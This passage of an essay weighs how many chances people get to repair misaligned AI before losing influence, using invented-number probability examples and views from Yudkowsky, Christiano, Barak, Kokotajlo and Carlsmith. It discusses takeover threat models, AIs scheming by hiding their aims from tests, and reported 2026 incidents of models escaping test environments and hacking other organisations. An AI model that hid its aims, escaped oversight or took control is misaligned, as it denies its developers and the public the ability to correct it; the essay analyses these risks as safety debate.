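An illustration with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose AIs take over six years after the first clear alignment failure. Noticing a failure, agreeing on what to do and repairing the system takes 18 months, and each attempt has a 40% chance of producing a repair that prevents the takeover. Let T be the number of months until takeover, L the number until people lose their influence, and c the length of one attempt. The number of usable retries, n, is the smaller of T and L divided by c, rounded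 down, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the chance that any one attempt succeeds. If people keep their influence until the takeover, they have 72/18 = 4 usable retries and an 87% chance of at least one success. If they lose their influence after two years, they have time for only one, and their chance falls to 40%. The takeover comes on the same date in both cases, and the AIs are no harder to align.

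This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they probably wouldn't be. The table shows what happens on two other assumptions.

| Chance that each attempt succeeds | Influence lasts six years | Influence lasts two years |
|---|---|---|
| 40% every time | 87% | 40% |
| 40%, then 50%, 60% and 70%, as people learn | 96% | 40% |
| 80% every time if known methods can work at all, but a 50% chance that they can't | 50% | 40% |

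If people learn from each failure, their later attempts are the most likely to succeed, and losing influence early takes those attempts away. If there is an even chance that no known method can work, retrying adds little, so losing three retries lowers the chance of success by only ten percentage points.

An early point of no return is therefore worst for people who expect to learn by trial and error, as Christiano does in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. It makes less difference to someone like Yudkowsky, who already expects most of what people learn from weak systems to fail on the first dangerous system.

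Assuming independence can also make success look too unlikely. In the dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a pessimist called Doomimir supposes that two dozen things change when AI becomes too powerful to correct. He supposes that people anticipate 18 of these changes and try to devise solutions, but he doubts that all of the solutions will work on the first critical try. If each solution had a 95% chance of working, and the chances were independent, all 18 would work only about 40% of the time.

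The other speaker, Simplicia, asks whether this resembles the multiple-stage fallacy, the mistake of making an outcome look improbable by splitting it into many steps and multiplying their probabilities. The objection has some force, because if all 18 solutions rested on the same sound theory, they would tend to work or fail together, and the chance that all of them worked could be close to 95%. Assuming independence can therefore make people too pessimistic about the parts of one attempt and too optimistic about a series of attempts.

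### Gradual progress and the time it takes to respond

Some alignment researchers have become more relaxed because progress has been gradual. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. He argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes, because no new model will suddenly gain a decisive strategic advantage. He thinks new models are too expensive and improve too slowly during training for that to happen, and that progress between models has been too smooth. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, also thinks the company can improve its safeguards step by step as its models improve.

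Developers do get more failures to study this way, but each retry also takes time. The length of the tasks AI can handle has recently been doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow about 23-fold over the 18 months of one attempt in the illustration. Even at the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would grow about sixfold. The finished repair would then have to work on a very different system from the one that failed.

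The step-by-step approach that *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* defends therefore works only if each repair is ready before the next model. A company might manage that for a fault it can fix by itself, but governments are slower. When the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems in July 2026, the earlier of the two new dates was about 16 months away. That wait alone is almost as long as a complete attempt in the illustration.

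OpenAI responded much faster that summer, pausing its frontier training weeks rather than months after disclosing the Hugging Face hack. But pausing didn't by itself fix the problem, and the company still had to shelve a later model in September. These events show that one company can quickly decide to try again, but not how often it will succeed.

The chance of success might also fall over time. A critic of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* says that Anthropic's own reports justify less confidence in its models' alignment than they used to. Much of the evidence that a model isn't hiding bad aims is that it isn't able to hide them, and that evidence gets weaker as models improve. If the chance of success in the illustration fell from 40% to 30%, 20% and 10% on later attempts, four retries would give a 70% chance of at least one success instead of 87%. People would then lose less by running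 out of retries early, but only because the later retries were less likely to succeed.

*Contra Collier on IABIED*, which defends Yudkowsky and Soares's book against a critical review by Collier, argues that the core case for danger doesn't need a fast intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve themselves. A shortage of retries doesn't need one either. People could run short of retries because AI improves quickly, because they lose influence early, or because they take years to agree on anything. Slower progress helps with the first problem, and it may help with the others if people use the extra time to prepare. But companies can use the same time to make everyone more dependent on their products.

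### Recognising the last usable retry

Carlsmith warns that people won't necessarily know when a critical try is happening. The engineers who lost contact with Viking 1, for example, thought they were sending it a helpful software update. The last usable retry might be even harder to recognise. In the illustration, people lose their influence after 24 months and each attempt takes 18 months, so the last attempt that can finish has to start by month 6, though month 7 may look no different from month 5. For the next year and a half, voters can still change the government and companies can still retrain their models, but any repair they begin will come too late.

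People might also think the last usable retry succeeded when it hadn't. In the discussion of Boaz Barak's *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Kokotajlo argues that tests will catch some kinds of misalignment and miss others. Each generation of AI will then probably seem better aligned than the last, while the faults tests can't detect may be getting worse.

One of Barak's co-authors on a paper about scheming (an AI hiding its real aims) similarly expects companies, for commercial reasons, to train their models directly against any misbehaviour they observe without fixing the cause. The observed rate of misbehaviour would then fall towards zero, which would look like progress. A company that did this after an accident could use up its last retry and publish the result as a success.

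However, some decisions will be easy to recognise as important. Handing most AI research over to AIs would be one, because people in the field have been warning about it for years. The committee in *AI 2027* knows that a great deal depends on its vote about Agent-4, and it still chooses wrongly. Hindsight could also mislead people. After a disaster, historians could probably find a dozen accidents that looked like the last chance to prevent it, but if people had lost their influence gradually, there may not have been a single last chance.

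Treating every failure as the last chance would be safe, but a company that stopped for 18 months each time would soon fall behind its rivals, and a public that heard "this is our last chance" every few months would stop listening. Preparing beforehand so that each response takes less time would be more practical. Governments could draft emergency laws and decide who has the authority to order a shutdown, and companies could keep older models ready to replace a faulty one. If an attempt took eight months instead of 18, two years would allow three retries, with a 78% chance of at least one success. The last useful starting date would also move from month 6 to month 16.

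Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) recommends this kind of preparation for companies. It compares early AGI to a child's first game of bowling, where bumpers keep a badly aimed ball out of the gutter. Developers would make it a top priority to build and test safeguards that let them change course if they found they had built or deployed a misaligned model. They wouldn't have to solve alignment on the first attempt, but they would still have to be able and willing to retrain or withdraw the model when the safeguards revealed a problem.

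### After the first dangerous AI

Even if people get the first critical try right, others may follow, as Kokotajlo and Carlsmith both point out, and people need influence over those later systems too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are ten more generations, and each has a 2% chance of a fatal failure if people can insist on careful testing but a 10% chance if they can't. The chance of getting through all ten is about 82% in the first case and 35% in the second.

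People could lose influence even if every AI were aligned with its owner. The persuasion tools in Kokotajlo's example could wreck public debate without disobeying anyone. A company could align its most powerful AI perfectly and still operate in a country unable to restrain less careful competitors. The reader who proposed the broader definition of a critical try has heard no principled plan for controlling what AI assistants do collectively, even if people can control each of their assistants individually.

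How serious this is depends on whom the first dangerous AI serves. If it does whatever its owner wants, and the owner is content to keep everyone else powerless, aligning it doesn't help anyone else. If it cares about people's ability to govern themselves, it might expose propaganda, give officials honest advice and help people regain the influence they had lost. Kokotajlo's example shows that successful alignment might not be enough, but it gives no reason to think a well-aligned AI couldn't repair the damage. The persuasion experiments don't settle whether it could, because they tested individuals rather than whole societies.

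People could also run out of usable retries and survive. Carlsmith points out that scheming might not arise by default, perhaps because of the way developers train AIs. If so, a company that had never learned to prevent scheming could deploy a very powerful AI without disaster. People who had lost their influence by then would have survived by luck, since they could not have corrected the AI if it had schemed. An early point of no return raises the chance of catastrophe only to the extent that AI will need correcting after it.

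### If the decisive period comes early

An early point of no return could also weaken the no-retries premise. If people win or lose their influence while AIs are still fairly weak, they will be able to survive most of the mistakes they make in that period.

Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, expects people to have many chances to get safety right before a failure could end the world, though he thinks they are quite capable of missing them all. He imagines an AI called Bob that starts with the work of an intern. Successive versions manage teams, then a town, then a province and finally a country. The no-retries argument requires every version of Bob to hide its bad intentions perfectly until the last promotion. Barak finds this highly unlikely, because current AIs aren't perfect at anything. He expects failures to become visible and to grow, with some causing real harm long before any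 AI could take over.

If he is right, people would lose by handling dozens of smaller failures badly, rather than by failing in their one attempt at aligning a superintelligence. There could also be many more retries than in the illustration. A company that can find and repair a fault in two months has time for 12 attempts in two years. Even if each attempt had only a 10% chance of producing a lasting solution, and the chances were independent, at least one would succeed about 72% of the time.

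In his reply to Barak, Kokotajlo agrees that progress will be fairly continuous but thinks it will be fast. He doesn't expect those failures to include an AI that takes over its developer's data centre, or wins the trust of the company's leaders, but is caught before it can do much more. If incidents like that happened repeatedly, he would accept that people had several chances to learn how to control AIs of that strength.

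The incidents of 2026 partly support both positions. Models escaped from testing environments and hacked into other organisations, so Barak was right that serious failures would show up before a takeover. But none of those models is known to have gained control of the company that made it, which is the kind of failure Kokotajlo thinks people would most need to study.

People might also get many retries but learn about the wrong systems. Another of Barak's readers imagines AIs that learn to hide their aims reliably at one level of capability but can't take over until they reach a much higher one. Researchers could then study only the schemers that hid their aims badly, which might differ in important ways from those that hid them well. Barak agrees that scheming is one of the harder problems to study, but he still expects useful results from current and upcoming models, even if the main result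 is that the problem is getting worse.

Political mistakes can often be corrected too. A legislature can amend a weak law, and voters can reverse a bad choice at the next election. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) takes a similar view of the transition to powerful AI, saying that humanity doesn't have to get everything right but must "avoid irrecoverable mistakes". But recoverable mistakes can add up. A country might postpone five laws regulating AI and survive each delay, then find that too many businesses depend on AI for it to pass a sixth.

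An early decisive period also wouldn't prevent a critical try later. Somebody could still build an AI able to overpower humanity, and alignment would still have to work the first time. The no-retries premise would be true of that AI, but it would be a poor guide to when people should act, because by then most of them could do nothing about the result. They would have more to gain from responding well to the failures of the systems they have now. Leike says that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because their models aren't really superhuman yet. Mistakes are easier to survive at this stage, but it is uncertain how much people can learn from them about a superhuman system.
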